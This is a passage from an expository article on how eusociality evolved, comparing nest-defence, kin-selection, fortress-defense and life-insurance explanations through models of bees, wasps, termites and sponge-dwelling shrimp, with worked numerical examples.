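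In the fifth stage, competition between colonies shapes their life cycles and castes. According to Wilson, colonies reach the point of no return when they evolve workers that differ anatomically from queens. He thinks such workers can arise when the genes for maternal care become active before foraging, reversing the order in their solitary ancestors. Boomsma sees no evidence of such a gradual path. If he is right, explaining how daughters came to stay at a nest may not explain how fixed castes originated.

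### Solitary bees forced to share a nest

Several experiments suggest that the behaviours needed for colony life can exist before colonies do. Researchers forced solitary bees of the genera *Ceratina* and *Lasioglossum* to share nests. The bees divided up the foraging, tunnelling and guarding, and in at least two species of *Lasioglossum* one bee led while another followed, as bees in simple societies do.

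Nowak and colleagues explain this with a model in which each bee starts a task once the need for it passes her threshold. Suppose one bee starts digging when the tunnel is slightly too short, and another only when it is much too short. The first bee keeps the tunnel long enough that the second never starts digging and is free to forage. Neither needs an instinct for cooperation, because a solitary bee already moves on to another job when one is finished, and the second bee does the same when her partner has done the digging.

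Wild females of the Japanese bee *Ceratina flavipes* nearly always nest alone, but in slightly more than 0.1% of nests two females cooperate. One lays the eggs and guards the entrance while the other forages.

These results make it easier to see how a colony could function as soon as daughters stopped leaving. Wilson calls such bees "spring-loaded" for eusociality. But a bee sacrifices much less by sharing chores than by giving up her own young, and the forced pairings do not show that selection would favour the larger sacrifice. Solitary bees, including *Ceratina*, may also have inherited these habits from social ancestors. Rehan, Leys and Schwarz (2012), in *A Mid-Cretaceous Origin of Sociality in Xylocopine Bees with Only Two Origins*, reconstructed the history of *Ceratina*'s subfamily and found that a simple form of sociality was ancestral, with at least four later returns to purely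 solitary nesting.

### The argument from rarity

Eusociality is rare even among animals with very close relatives. Wilson finds eusocial species in only 15 of about 2,600 living families of insects and other arthropods, and counts 13 separate origins. Haplodiploidy and clonal reproduction are both widespread, and clones have the highest relatedness possible, yet Nowak and colleagues list only one major clonal group, the gall-making aphids, as eusocial.

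The lineages with simple societies all have nests that their occupants can defend. The 2010 paper lists stinging wasps, sweat bees, carpenter bees and their relatives, sponge-dwelling shrimp, one family of termites, some aphids and thrips, ambrosia beetles and naked mole rats. Parental care without a nest does not seem to be enough. Adult *Pselaphacus* beetles, for example, lead their larvae to fungi to feed. Care of this kind is common among insects but has never been known to produce workers.

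| Group | Approximate number of species | Nesting habits | Known eusociality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasitoid wasps and their relatives | 70,000 | Females travel from prey to prey | None, by Wilson's count |
| Sawflies and horntails | 4,000–5,000 | No nests, though some larvae cluster together | None |
| Stinging wasps, bees and ants | 50,000–60,000 | Many build nests | At least 7 origins |
| Aphids and adelgids | 4,000 | A few live in galls, most in the open | A handful of species, all in galls |

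The first three groups in the table are all haplodiploid, so haplodiploidy cannot explain the contrast among them. However, the species counts make the case for ecology look stronger than it is, because related species inherit their habits from common ancestors. The 70,000 species of parasitoids and their relatives therefore provide far fewer than 70,000 independent tests.

The count of zero is also disputable. In some parasitoid wasps, one egg divides into many genetically identical embryos inside a host, and some of the larvae become soldiers. Biologists have known of these soldiers since 1981, but many refuse to call the wasps eusocial because their generations do not overlap in the usual way. *The weird eusociality of polyembryonic parasites* (2021) criticises this exclusion, especially since support has grown for calling flatworms with soldier castes eusocial. Including these animals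 would give clones a larger share of the known cases. It would not weaken the argument about nests much, because a host's body provides both food and shelter.

Foster and colleagues had already given the main reply in 2006, which is that Hamilton's rule never implied that close relatedness was sufficient. An aphid feeding on an open leaf among her clones has an *r* of 1, but if she can do nothing to help them, *b* is close to zero and selection will not favour giving up her own young. A gall with one entrance raises *b*, because a soldier at the entrance can protect everyone inside. Hamilton's rule therefore predicts that eusociality will be rare among clones if opportunities to help are rare. This rarity is a serious problem only for the claim that relatedness alone determines which lineages become eusocial.

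### Nests without workers

Nests are also common among species that never became eusocial. Many of the 50,000 to 60,000 species of stinging wasps, bees and ants build nests, but eusociality arose only a few times among them. Many bark and ambrosia beetles dig burrows and care for their young there, yet only one is known to be eusocial. Nowak and Allen accept that thousands of species feed their young progressively and that very few became eusocial. They conclude that relatedness is "not the answer", since it is the same in all of these species. By the same reasoning, a nest cannot be the whole answer either, because very few of the species that feed their larvae in a nest became eusocial.

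The bees that Rehan and colleagues studied had even more of the conditions thought to lead to eusociality. They had nests, and their common ancestor lived in very small groups. Yet worker castes whose members never reproduce evolved only twice in the subfamily, and only one of those origins led to queens and workers with distinct bodies. Rehan and colleagues conclude that the barriers to eusociality are extremely high.

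Communal bees are a harder case for Wilson. Several females share a nest and care for the brood together, but each still reproduces. All six bee families he recognises include communal species, and most of these species occupy their nests for many generations. He knew of no case in which this arrangement had led to eusociality. He attributes the low relatedness in these groups partly to the danger of inbreeding. In *Lasioglossum hemichalceum*, females tend to leave when the nest is large and their brothers are present, so nestmates are often unrelated. Wilson uses this to show that a powerful force works against family groups. But if relatedness is necessary for eusociality, we would expect communal bees to lack workers despite their lasting nests and cooperation, because their relatedness is low.

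The comparisons therefore support a defensible nest as a near-universal condition for eusociality, but they do not separate the nest's effect from that of family life. Nowak and colleagues observe that every known colony grows by adding offspring who serve as workers, whether one female or several animals founded it. Yet they call the advantage of the nest "the causative agent" and say that grouping by family can at most speed up the spread of the genes involved. The pattern does not support so strong a conclusion, because eusocial lineages have both nests and families. Nowak and colleagues criticised the 2008 study of mating habits for lacking data on solitary relatives, but their own list of nesting species has a similar weakness, because it does not compare otherwise similar lineages with and without nests.

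### A model of daughters who stay

Nowak and colleagues built a mathematical model to explain why so few nesting species became eusocial. It starts with solitary insects whose daughters all leave the nest. A mutation then makes each daughter stay with probability *q*. Daughters who stay become workers and have no young, while those who leave found their own nests.

The simplest version has no males, so daughters inherit the mutation unchanged. A solitary mother produces offspring at rate *b*₀ and dies at rate *d*₀, so her strategy grows at rate *b*₀ − *d*₀. A mother with the mutation has the same rates until her colony, including herself, reaches a critical size. From then on, her birth rate is *b* and her death rate is *d*. Her rates change because she may be able to stay at home, lay eggs while workers forage, and face fewer predators. The mutation outcompetes the solitary strategy if the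 population of colonies it produces grows faster than *b*₀ − *d*₀.

The mutation has the best chance when a single helper is enough and workers do not die. The condition is then

*b* − 2*d* > 2(*b*₀ − *d*₀)

The factor of two appears because a daughter who stays with her mother shares one nest where there would otherwise have been two. Together they must found more new nests than they would have separately. Later offspring count for less in a growing population, and with this discount a queen with a helper is worth *b*/(*d* + *b*₀ − *d*₀) solitary nests. That number must exceed 2, which gives the condition above.

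Suppose that *b*₀ is 0.5 and *d*₀ is 0.1 per day, so that a solitary mother produces a surviving egg every other day and lives for ten days on average. If a helper does not change her death rate, then *d* is also 0.1 and *b* − 0.2 must exceed 0.8, so her birth rate must more than double, to above 1. If the helper also reduces her death rate to 0.01, a birth rate above 0.82 is enough.

Meeting the condition guarantees only that the mutation can spread at some value of *q*. In this version, *q* must be below 1 − 2(*b*₀ − *d*₀ + *d*)/*b*. With *b* at 2 and the death rate unchanged, the mutation spreads if fewer than half of the daughters stay. If more stay, the colony has plenty of workers, but too few daughters leave to found new nests.

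### When one helper is not enough

The requirement rises steeply if the benefits appear only once the colony is larger. The 2 on each side of the condition then becomes a larger number, *k*. The last two columns below apply the formula to the solitary mother in the example.

| Workers needed before the queen benefits | *k* | Required increase in birth rate if her death rate stays at 0.1 | Required increase if her death rate falls to 0.01 |
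|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | more than 2 times | more than 1.6 times |
| 2 | 9 | more than 9 times | more than 7.4 times |
| 3 | 28 | more than 28 times | more than 23 times |
| 4 | about 76 | about 76 times | about 62 times |
| 5 | about 196 | about 196 times | about 161 times |

If it takes two workers to benefit the queen, the first adds nothing until the second arrives, and the queen may die before then. Each daughter who stays too early also gives up founding her own nest. Nowak and colleagues therefore conclude that eusociality is hard to evolve despite its obvious advantages, and that for it to evolve, even a few workers must make a large difference to the queen.

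In their main example, once a queen has two workers, she lays eight times as fast (her birth rate rises from 0.5 to 4) and lives ten times as long (her death rate drops from 0.1 to 0.01). The example also assumes that food scarcity limits population growth, that workers die at the same rate as solitary females, and that a colony disappears when its queen dies. Without sexual reproduction, eusociality wins when *q* is between about 0.36 and 0.9. Nowak and colleagues report that a sevenfold increase in the birth rate would not have been enough with the other values unchanged.

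They then added males and haplodiploid inheritance. In their main calculation, the allele for staying, *a*, is recessive, so daughters with two copies stay with probability *q* and all others leave. The result depends on how common the allele is at the start.

| Probability that an *aa* daughter stays | Allele rare at first | Allele common at first |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.26 | Solitary life wins | Solitary life wins |
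| 0.26 to 0.7 | Solitary life wins | Eusociality wins |
| 0.7 to 0.88 | Eusociality wins | Eusociality wins |
| Above 0.88 | Both alleles persist | Both alleles persist |

While the allele is rare, the first colonies come from mothers who carry one copy and mate with a male who carries it, so only half of their daughters have two copies. At *q* = 0.7, about 35% of the daughters in such a colony stay, which is close to the lower limit in the asexual version of the model. Once the allele is common, most mothers have two copies, all their daughters can stay, and a much lower *q* is enough. Eusociality is therefore easier to maintain than to evolve. Nowak and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why it is rare among lineages but so successful where it exists.

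Some of the difficulty comes from the model's assumptions. In real insects, the first worker may help somewhat, and a surviving worker may take over when the queen dies. Field and Toyoizumi (2019), in *The evolution of eusociality: no risk-return tradeoff but the ecology matters*, explored both possibilities in a later model by Fu and colleagues, who had inferred that eusociality is rare because producing workers delays a mother's reproductive return and is therefore risky. When Field and Toyoizumi let productivity rise gradually with each worker and let workers inherit the egg-laying, the trade-off between risk and return disappeared. The large increases in the 2010 example are therefore not a general estimate of what eusociality requires.

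Nowak and colleagues also say that a longer life for the queen is not enough and that her birth rate must rise. This is true in the example with one helper, where even a queen who never died would need a birth rate above 0.8, but it does not follow from their equations in general. When food limits the population and workers do not die, the model's condition for one helper becomes *b*/*d* > 2*b*₀/*d*₀. A queen whose death rate fell by more than half would meet it without laying eggs any faster. A safe nest might therefore help mainly by keeping the queen alive.

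### What the 2010 paper concludes about relatedness and workers

Nowak and colleagues conclude that "relatedness does not drive the evolution of eusociality." They imagine the allele for staying arising in thousands of haplodiploid species that feed their young progressively. It would succeed in some and fail in others, depending on how workers affect the queen's birth and death rates. Relatedness would be the same in all of them, so it could not explain the difference. In their view, colonies consist of relatives because daughters stay with their mother, so relatedness is a consequence of eusociality and not a cause.

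Nowak and Allen later denied that the paper had said relatedness does not matter in general. They said its claim was about which of many equally related species become eusocial, and supporters of Hamilton's rule already accept that claim. But a model in which every worker helps her own mother cannot show that the allele would spread just as well if she helped a stranger. The allele survives in the model because the queen and the daughters who leave can carry it too, which is how Hamilton explained sterile workers. Testing whether relatedness has an effect requires a version of the model in which relatedness varies, and other biologists later built one.

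The paper's second conclusion is that workers are not independent agents. Their traits depend on the alleles in the queen and in the sperm she has stored, so Nowak and colleagues describe them as "robots" that the queen builds as part of her reproductive strategy. They see no altruism to explain, because a colony needs both the daughters who stay and those who leave, and neither group is selfish or generous. Selection in the model acts on one level, between queens and solitary females or among queens, and the model treats each colony as an extension of its queen. In 2008, Wilson had instead considered selection between groups the main force. This focus on the queen also supports the paper's broader case against inclusive fitness theory, which explains helping from the worker's perspective.

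The comparison with robots does not fit the genetics of the model very well. The model assumes offspring control, meaning that the allele acts in the daughters. If a queen with one copy mates with a male carrying it, some of her daughters may stay and others always leave, depending on what each inherited. Under maternal control, a gene in the queen would determine whether her daughters stay, regardless of their own genes. The two can lead to different results whenever a mother gains from keeping a daughter who would do better by leaving. Nowak and Allen reply that everyone understands this difference, and that the remark about robots was meant to distinguish a mother and her offspring staying together from independent animals coming together.

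## Fortress defense: staying to hold a valuable home

The biologists David Queller and Joan Strassmann set out a third position in *Kin Selection and Social Insects* (1998). They treated relatedness and ecology as complementary causes, because kinship supplies *r* in Hamilton's rule while ecology largely determines *b* and *c*. They proposed two main explanations for how a helper can achieve more in a colony than she could for her own young, even though she does the same kinds of work in both cases. In fortress defense, offspring stay to hold a home that contains or adjoins their food. In life insurance, surviving group members finish raising the young of a carer who dies.

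Queller (2016) concedes in *Kin Selection and Its Discontents* that supporters of kin selection have paid more attention to relatedness than to costs and benefits. Relatedness was the newest part of Hamilton's theory, and genetic markers later made it the easiest part to measure. Costs are harder to measure because females who become workers may be in worse condition than those who breed, so a breeder's success can overstate what a worker gave up.

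A fortress is much the same as Wilson's defensible nest, but in Queller and Strassmann's account, the benefits of defending it must still go to relatives.

### Why a daughter stays

Fortress defenders live in protected sites that have room for a growing group and usually contain food. The young need little feeding, so a helper is often most useful as a guard. Strassmann and Queller use this to explain why the first specialised helpers in such species are generally soldiers.

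Leaving home is dangerous. In Strassmann and Queller's example, a mother is safe at home, and a daughter who leaves survives the search for a new site with probability *s*. The two females produce 1 + *s* broods on average if the daughter leaves, and 2 if she stays and doubles her mother's output. The whole advantage of staying comes from avoiding the journey, so the daughter does not have to work any better in company than alone.

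The example assumes that siblings are as valuable to the daughter as her own offspring. More generally, if she adds *h* broods to her mother's output by staying, selection favours staying when

*r*(siblings) × *h* > 1/2 × *s*

The table gives the survival rate below which staying is better, using the average relatedness for a brood with equal numbers of each sex.

| Family at home | Average relatedness to the brood | Helper as productive as her mother (*h* = 1) | Helper half as productive (*h* = 0.5) |
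|---|---|---|---|
| One father | 1/2 | below 100% | below 50% |
| Two equally successful fathers | 3/8 | below 75% | below 37.5% |
| Very many fathers | close to 1/4 | below about 50% | below about 25% |
| Unrelated brood | 0 | never | never |

If only one in ten daughters survives the journey, a helper in a family with very many fathers needs to be only about a fifth as productive as her mother. Danger outside can therefore make up for low relatedness, but not for zero relatedness.

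### Homes in wood, galls and burrows

Termites are the largest group of fortress defenders. They evolved from cockroaches, and many species still live inside the wood they eat. *Termite colonies from mid-Cretaceous Myanmar demonstrate their early eusocial lifestyle* argues from fossil colonies that early eusocial termites lived in damp wood.

Judging from living termites, sterile soldiers seem to have evolved before sterile workers, as predicted. According to *Developmental Pathways of Psammotermes hybostoma*, the common ancestor of termites already had soldiers, and only a few groups later lost them. *Reproductive Soldier Development Is Controlled by Direct Physical Interactions* describes soldiers as the first permanently sterile caste. In many species outside the family Termitidae, by contrast, workers can still become breeders. Termitidae contains more than three-quarters of all termite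 species, and *Termites, hemimetabolous diploid white ants?* notes that both workers and soldiers in this family have a greatly reduced ability to reproduce.

The value of a home helps explain why termites defend it, but not how soldiers evolved their weapons. *Psammotermes* soldiers, for example, have long biting jaws and a gland full of toxic, irritating compounds. Like the traits of Darwin's sterile ants, these weapons can improve only through relatives who breed, so Queller argues that worker traits cannot respond to selection without relatedness.

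The other fortress defenders have similar homes but inherit their genes in different ways.

| Animals | Home | Genetic system | Helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termites | Wood, in many species | Two sets of genes in both sexes | Soldiers and workers of both sexes |
| Social aphids | Plant galls | Clones | Soldiers |
| Social thrips | Plant galls | Haplodiploidy | Soldiers |
| One species of ambrosia beetle | Tunnels in wood | Two sets of genes in both sexes | Workers |
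| *Synalpheus* shrimp | Living sponges | Two sets of genes in both sexes | Workers of both sexes |
| Naked mole rats | Burrows | Two sets of genes in both sexes | Workers of both sexes |

All six groups have a home worth keeping, although they do not all share one genetic system. However, they also live with relatives, as do the nesting insects that Wilson compared.

Naked mole rats fit the fortress defense pattern less well than the other examples. Their burrows protect them, but helpers must dig for scattered tubers as well as guard the home. They also have no sterile soldier caste. Queller and Strassmann thought that neither of their two routes applied to most social vertebrates, and they doubted that a single ecological explanation could cover both vertebrates and insects.

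### Shrimp that live in sponges

Snapping shrimp of the genus *Synalpheus* allow a better test of kinship's role, because closely related species live in the same kind of home, a sponge, but differ in their social lives. Duffy et al. describe species that range from pair-living to communal to eusocial. *Synalpheus* has evolved eusociality at least four times within a group that began to diversify only about 5 to 7 million years ago, according to *The complete mitochondrial genome of the eusocial sponge-dwelling snapping shrimp Synalpheus microneptunus*. Eusocial colonies have one or a few queens and up to several hundred workers. In the few species whose behaviour biologists have observed, colony members defend the sponge together.

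In *Synalpheus regalis*, many offspring stay in the sponge where they were born even as adults. Duffy et al. (2002) give an average relatedness of 0.50 among colony members, the value expected for full siblings.

Communal shrimp also live in large groups inside sponges, but the adults are unrelated and share reproduction roughly equally. Solomon Chak, Dustin Rubenstein and their colleagues compared the evolutionary histories of pair-forming, communal and eusocial species. In Columbia News' *Independent Evolutionary Origins of Complex Sociality in Marine Life*, Chak reports that eusociality arose only where parents and offspring formed family groups, and never from communal life.

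This is stronger evidence for kinship than the insect comparisons in the previous section, where eusocial lineages had both nests and families. Communal shrimp also live in groups that share a home, but the groups are not families, and none of these shrimp evolved workers. The comparison would be more decisive if it included more than a handful of origins and if measurements showed that communal groups gain as much from shared defence as families do.

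Duffy and his colleagues also examined the habitat saturation hypothesis, which holds that young animals stay at home because nearly all suitable sites are taken. It also implies that organised groups should compete better for those sites than loose groups or single animals. The pattern of occupied sponges supported the first part. An earlier comparison across species had given indirect support for a link between social life and competition, but the team knew of no experiment that had tested the hypothesis.

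Eusocial species competed well for a time, dominating the sponge-dwelling shrimp of much of the Caribbean for at least two decades. But *Decline and Local Extinction of Caribbean Eusocial Shrimp* (Duffy, Macdonald and colleagues, 2013) reports that three of the four eusocial species once abundant on shallow reefs in central Belize were absent from the 2012 collections. Colonies had become much smaller before they vanished, and more of them had no queen.

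The decline shows that eusociality does not guarantee lasting success, but it is weak evidence about how eusociality began. The earlier abundance is also hard to interpret, because full sponges may have favoured staying at home, or colonies may have filled the sponges after eusociality evolved.

### When unrelated termite colonies merge

Merging colonies are harder to explain if cooperation is closely tied to kinship. The dampwood termite *Zootermopsis nevadensis* founds its colonies after large mating flights, when many pairs settle in the same fallen tree. *Diversity of Termite Breeding Systems* reports that neighbouring young colonies frequently meet, often killing a king or queen and then merging.

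Live Science's *Termite Battles May Explain Evolution of Social Insects* describes how Barbara Thorne of the University of Maryland and her colleagues staged meetings between unrelated termite colonies and used genetic markers to trace the families. After kings or queens had died, the survivors from both families cooperated as one colony. Some workers, from either family or both, then developed into replacement breeders and took over the combined resources.

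Other termites also tolerate strangers. In one sample of *Mastotermes darwiniensis*, 5 of 19 colonies contained more than one family. *Increased genetic diversity from colony merging in termites does not improve survival* reports that 27 of 28 pairings of groups from different *Reticulitermes flavipes* colonies merged without aggression. The same termites did fight members of a related species, so the test conditions had not made them passive.

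In *Lack of aggression and apparent altruism towards intruders in a primitive termite*, Cooney, Vitikainen and colleagues (2016) found that workers of the termite *Pterotermes occidentis* could distinguish intruders from nestmates but treated the intruders more cooperatively.

If two full-sibling families of equal size merge, a member's average relatedness to the whole group falls from about 1/2 to about 1/4. Workers may still benefit from staying because they can inherit the nest. In *Homebound Termites Answer 150-Year-Old Evolution Question* (2009), Thorne suggests that workers had a better chance of inheriting the nest than of founding a colony outside, and that the killing of kings and queens first led young termites to stay. Thorne, Breisch and Muscedere (2003), in *Evolution of eusociality and the soldier caste in termites*, had already proposed that competition between colonies and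 early inheritance drove the evolution of both eusociality and soldiers.

The chance of inheriting the nest explains workers that can still breed much better than it explains soldiers, which almost never can. A few primitive termites have fighters with working reproductive organs, and some biologists think these evolved for battles between young colonies. Weapons may therefore have helped their bearers breed at first, but this does not explain why ordinary soldiers became sterile.

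Soldiers in merged colonies also protect termites from the other family. Padget, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Sharing the cost?*, modelled how many soldiers a colony should produce before and after a merger. Each soldier costs its own family potential breeders, but protects the winged young of both families when they leave to found colonies. If a family devotes a share *I* of its resources to soldiers, its reproductive output before the merger is

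(1 − *cI*)(1 + *bI*)

where *c* is the cost of soldiers and *b* their benefit. Suppose that *c* = 1 and *b* = 10. The best share is then 45%. If two equal families merge and each keeps control of its own investment, the best share drops to about 27%, because half the benefit of each soldier goes to the other family. Each family's output also falls by about 11%.

Padget and colleagues therefore predict that merged colonies will usually invest less in soldiers. But in some field and laboratory reports, soldiers persist or become more common after a merger, which fits the model only if merged colonies need fewer resources to produce each soldier. The model also treats each family as a single decision-maker, so it leaves out conflict within families.

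These termites show that a colony can keep working after its average relatedness drops, but not that soldiers or workers could evolve among unrelated termites. Each *Zootermopsis* colony starts as a family, and its members inherit bodies and habits that evolved earlier. *A new narrative for social immunity research in termites* also reports stable cooperation in mixed colonies of *Silvestritermes euamignathus*, a species in the family Termitidae. Workers in this family can rarely breed, so they give up little by helping.

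Mergers may have begun early in termite evolution, however, unlike multiple mating in honeybees, which developed late. Thorne and her colleagues think that *Zootermopsis* lives much as the ancestors of termites did. If those ancestors' colonies also merged often, soldiers evolved where some of their help went to unrelated termites. This is consistent with Hamilton's rule, since average relatedness stayed above zero. It would be harder to reconcile with the claim that sterile castes evolved only where helpers raised full siblings throughout their lives. How often ancestral colonies merged is uncertain, as it is even for living species.

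### Can scarce nest sites be enough?

Avila and Fromhage (2015) argue in *No Synergy Needed* that sterile helpers can evolve without synergy if daughters who leave have little chance of founding a nest. Synergy means that a group produces more than its members could separately, and it is often thought necessary for fortress defense.

Like the 2010 model, theirs starts with solitary females and a mutation that makes offspring stay as sterile helpers. Here the mutation has this effect only until the colony reaches its maximum size, which is four in the main runs. Each helper raises her mother's birth rate by *β* times the rate the mother could achieve alone. If helpers do not affect the mother's lifespan, there is synergy only when *β* exceeds 1. In one version of the model, food shortages limit the population by lowering birth rates. In the other, a shortage of nest sites prevents many daughters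 from breeding.

When nest sites were scarce, sterile helpers could evolve with *β* at only 0.5, which means the first helper raises the colony's output from 1 to 1.5 and output per adult drops to 0.75. Scarce nest sites widened the conditions for eusociality much more than either single mating or haplodiploidy did. Helpers could also evolve if all they did was make their mother live longer, contrary to the 2010 paper's claim that her birth rate must rise.

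One of the runs shows why inefficient helpers can succeed. An unaided mother produces one daughter and one son per unit of time and lives for ten units on average, so she has 20 offspring. In a stable population, only one of her ten daughters replaces her. A daughter who leaves therefore has a one in ten chance of breeding and can expect two offspring. If she stays, she adds one sibling per unit of time while she and her mother are both alive, which is five units on average, so she gains five siblings in place of two offspring.

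With one father, the siblings are worth 5 × 1/2, or 2.5, compared with 2 × 1/2, or 1, for the offspring. With very many fathers, the siblings are worth about 5 × 1/4, or 1.25, which is still more than the offspring. This count is rough because a gene that keeps its carriers at home also changes how closely helpers are related to the siblings who leave.

In 2000, Pen and Weissing concluded that such constraints make no difference unless helpers can inherit the nest. They reasoned that when fewer daughters find a site, those who do have correspondingly more descendants, so a daughter who leaves can expect the same number of offspring however scarce sites are. Avila and Fromhage agree that scarcity does not change *c*, but find that it raises *b*. Where few daughters can breed, mothers must produce many young for the population to remain stable, and a helper of a given efficiency then adds more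 siblings. To add one sibling per unit of time, a helper must be twice as efficient as her mother if the mother alone rears half an offspring in that time, but only a tenth as efficient if the mother rears ten.

Pen and Weissing had instead assumed that a helper adds the same number of siblings in every environment. The disagreement is therefore about whether a helper's contribution grows with her mother's fecundity. Such growth is plausible for a soldier, since keeping an enemy out of a gall can save a hundred young as easily as ten. For a forager, it is plausible only where easily collected food is what makes mothers productive.

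Avila and Fromhage classify fortress defense as a form of synergy, in which a group can hold a home that no member could hold alone. Their model shows that eusociality can evolve without this synergy. That result is compatible with Strassmann and Queller's account of fortress defense, because the daughter in their example gains simply by avoiding a dangerous journey.

In the model, a higher death rate among those who leave favours staying where food limits the population, as the example suggests. Where nest sites limit it, however, the death rate makes little difference, presumably because each death leaves less competition for the vacant sites. To judge whether danger outside the nest favoured eusociality, biologists therefore also need to know what limited the ancestral population.

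There is much evidence that ant, bee and termite females who leave to start nests rarely succeed, but this may not have been true of their ancestors. Avila and Fromhage propose testing whether eusociality arose more often in lineages where founding a nest was already difficult.

If it did, part of the argument for the monogamy hypothesis would be weaker, because helpers who add more than two siblings for each offspring they give up do not need a singly mated mother. But that would not explain why the eusocial insects in the 2008 study had singly mated ancestors.

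The model also does not explain why no birds have evolved a sterile caste, although many help at the nest and territories are often scarce for them too. Avila and Fromhage accept Boomsma's suggestion that permanent helpers may not evolve in birds because parents change mates.

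## Life insurance: relatives finish the work if a carer dies

Most social wasps and bees forage outside the nest, so some of them have to risk their lives however safe the nest is. The larvae are helpless, and in many facultatively eusocial insects they need continuous care for longer than an adult can expect to live. A lone mother is therefore likely to die before her young are grown, and they usually die too.

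If a helper dies before the young she fed are grown, her work may still help them survive, because her nestmates can finish raising them. Queller and Strassmann describe this life insurance as a route to eusociality, alongside fortress defense. It can make helping more productive than breeding alone even if a helper finds no more food per day than a lone mother and is just as likely to die.

### Head starts and assured returns

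Queller (1989) set out the first version of the argument, in which a helper's advantage comes at the start of her working life, in *Reproductive head starts of workers*. A daughter who becomes an adult in her mother's nest finds partly grown larvae, and a few days of her work may bring some of them to independence, whereas a daughter who leaves has to start with eggs and survive the whole period of care. Using published data from four species of polistine wasps, the group that includes paper wasps, Queller found that high adult mortality and a long period of offspring dependence together gave workers a large advantage.

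In *Evolution of eusociality*, Raghavendra Gadagkar (1990) considered how a helper's death affects her fitness, and called his version of the argument "assured fitness returns". A lone foundress gains nothing unless she survives until her young are independent, whereas a worker gains in proportion to the work she has done, even if she works only briefly.

A helper gets a head start only if the nest already has part-grown young when she begins work, and she gets assured returns only if other carers survive her to finish raising the young. A daughter who stays with her mother can have both. Females who found a nest together have no brood yet, so at first they have only the assured returns.

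Gadagkar later added that the advantage of helping grows if females mature slowly. A young wasp can feed larvae before her ovaries develop, but if she leaves to breed, she has to survive until she matures and then long enough to raise her own larvae.

These arguments take the length of care as given. In *Extended parental care and the origin of eusociality* (1994), Queller considered what happens if several short-lived adults whose lives overlap can together provide care for longer than any one of them lives. More of their young survive. He proposed that this advantage helped eusociality originate and later made social insects so successful.

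### A worked example

Suppose that young need 30 days of care and that a carer survives each day with probability 0.97. A lone mother survives all 30 days with probability 0.97³⁰, or 0.40. Carers live for about 32 days on average, but half die within about 23 days.

If others always finish a helper's work, each day that she survives counts for one-thirtieth of the total. On average she keeps

(0.97 + 0.97² + … + 0.97³⁰)/30 = 0.65

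of the value of a full 30 days. That is 1.6 times as much as the lone mother's 0.40. If helping is otherwise as productive as breeding, it pays as long as the helper's relatedness to the young is above 0.5/1.6, or about 0.31. Without insurance it would have to be above 0.5. Helping would pay even if three males had fathered equal shares of the brood, and with four fathers the helper would roughly break even.

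| Days of care | Daily survival | Chance that a lone mother finishes | Share of a helper's work that counts | Relatedness at which helping breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 15 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| 60 | 0.97 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.18 |

In two of these cases, the required relatedness is below 1/4. If her mother is the only queen, a daughter would then do better by helping, no matter how many males her mother had mated with.

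The calculation assumes that every day of care is equally valuable and that a carer's risk of death is the same at every age and for both lone mothers and helpers. It also assumes that a lone mother's young all die if she dies early. Most importantly, it assumes that someone always survives to finish the work and can do so without neglecting other young.

This last assumption is least realistic in the first small groups, where it matters most. If a nest contains only a mother and one helper, the helper's unfinished work survives only if her mother lives to the end of the 30 days. This reduces the share of the value the helper keeps from 0.65 to about 0.50 and raises the relatedness she needs to 0.40. Her relatedness to a brood with two equally successful fathers is 3/8 (0.375), which is slightly too low. Insurance therefore makes up for less of the effect of multiple mating in a new colony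 than in a large one.

The same numbers give the value of a head start. Suppose nobody will take over if the helper dies, but the nest always contains young that need only ten more days of care. In 30 days she can finish raising three of them in turn, and she gets credit for a third of each because others provided the first 20 days of care. Her expected return is (0.74 + 0.54 + 0.40)/3, or 0.56. If the young needed even less care, the figure would approach 0.65, the value under assured returns. The two advantages overlap, so multiplying them would overstate the benefit of helping.

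### Removing helpers from wasp nests

Jeremy Field and his colleagues tested the insurance idea in 2000 on *Liostenogaster flavolineata*, a Malaysian hover wasp whose females queue to breed. They removed some of the helpers from nests with several females to simulate their deaths. This left the remaining wasps with more young than a group of their size would normally raise. If insurance works, they should still raise the extra young.

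The remaining adults kept rearing the larger larvae but not the smaller ones, which they may have fed to the larger ones. Most of the brood that the missing helpers had partly reared still reached maturity. Raising the extra young did not make the adults die sooner or the brood develop more slowly, although the reduced groups probably benefited from recruiting more helpers for a short time.

This supports the assumption that survivors can finish the work at little cost, but it doesn't show that they finish all of it. If survivors in the worked example abandoned all young that had received less than 15 days of care, a helper would keep 0.57 of the value of her work, and the relatedness she needs would rise from 0.31 to 0.35.

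Hover wasp helpers give up a chance to breed, so they need some compensation for staying, such as life insurance. In an earlier experiment, researchers left a single helper on each of 22 nests and removed all the other adults. After 18 days, 19 of the helpers were still there, and 18 of those had mated and had fully formed ovaries, like normal breeders. Most had probably laid eggs.

*Insurance-based advantages for subordinate co-foundresses in a temperate paper wasp*, by Shreeves, Cant and colleagues, reports a similar result in a wasp from a cooler climate. The researchers removed helpers from groups of *Polistes dominulus* females that had founded nests together. The remaining wasps again raised more young than they normally would, which preserved the missing helpers' investment. The researchers suggest that wasps, which can use small larvae as a food store, may therefore cope with deaths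 better than vertebrates.

These experiments test what happens after a helper dies. They don't show why the first daughters stayed, because both species were already social and their ability to rescue a dead helper's brood may have evolved after group living did. To learn whether insurance was available when group living began, biologists need evidence from species that normally nest alone.

### Insurance without feeding

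Bonifacii and Field, in *Extended parental care in the mass provisioning silk wasp, Microstigmus rosae*, describe a mass provisioner whose adults continue to care for the brood. Without such care, insurance seems to require progressive provisioning, since the young of a mass provisioner already have all their food and might survive their mother's death. To measure how much the adults' presence mattered, Bonifacii and Field permanently removed the females from 14 nests and compared the brood after ten days with the brood in 15 nests whose females they had caught and immediately released.

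According to *Role specialization and reproductive division of labour at the origin of eusociality* (Field 2025), life insurance could require only that surviving nestmates guard fully fed young. A solitary species could then benefit without a new way of feeding larvae. This would also make life insurance harder to distinguish from fortress defense, because the survivors would finish the work by defending the nest.

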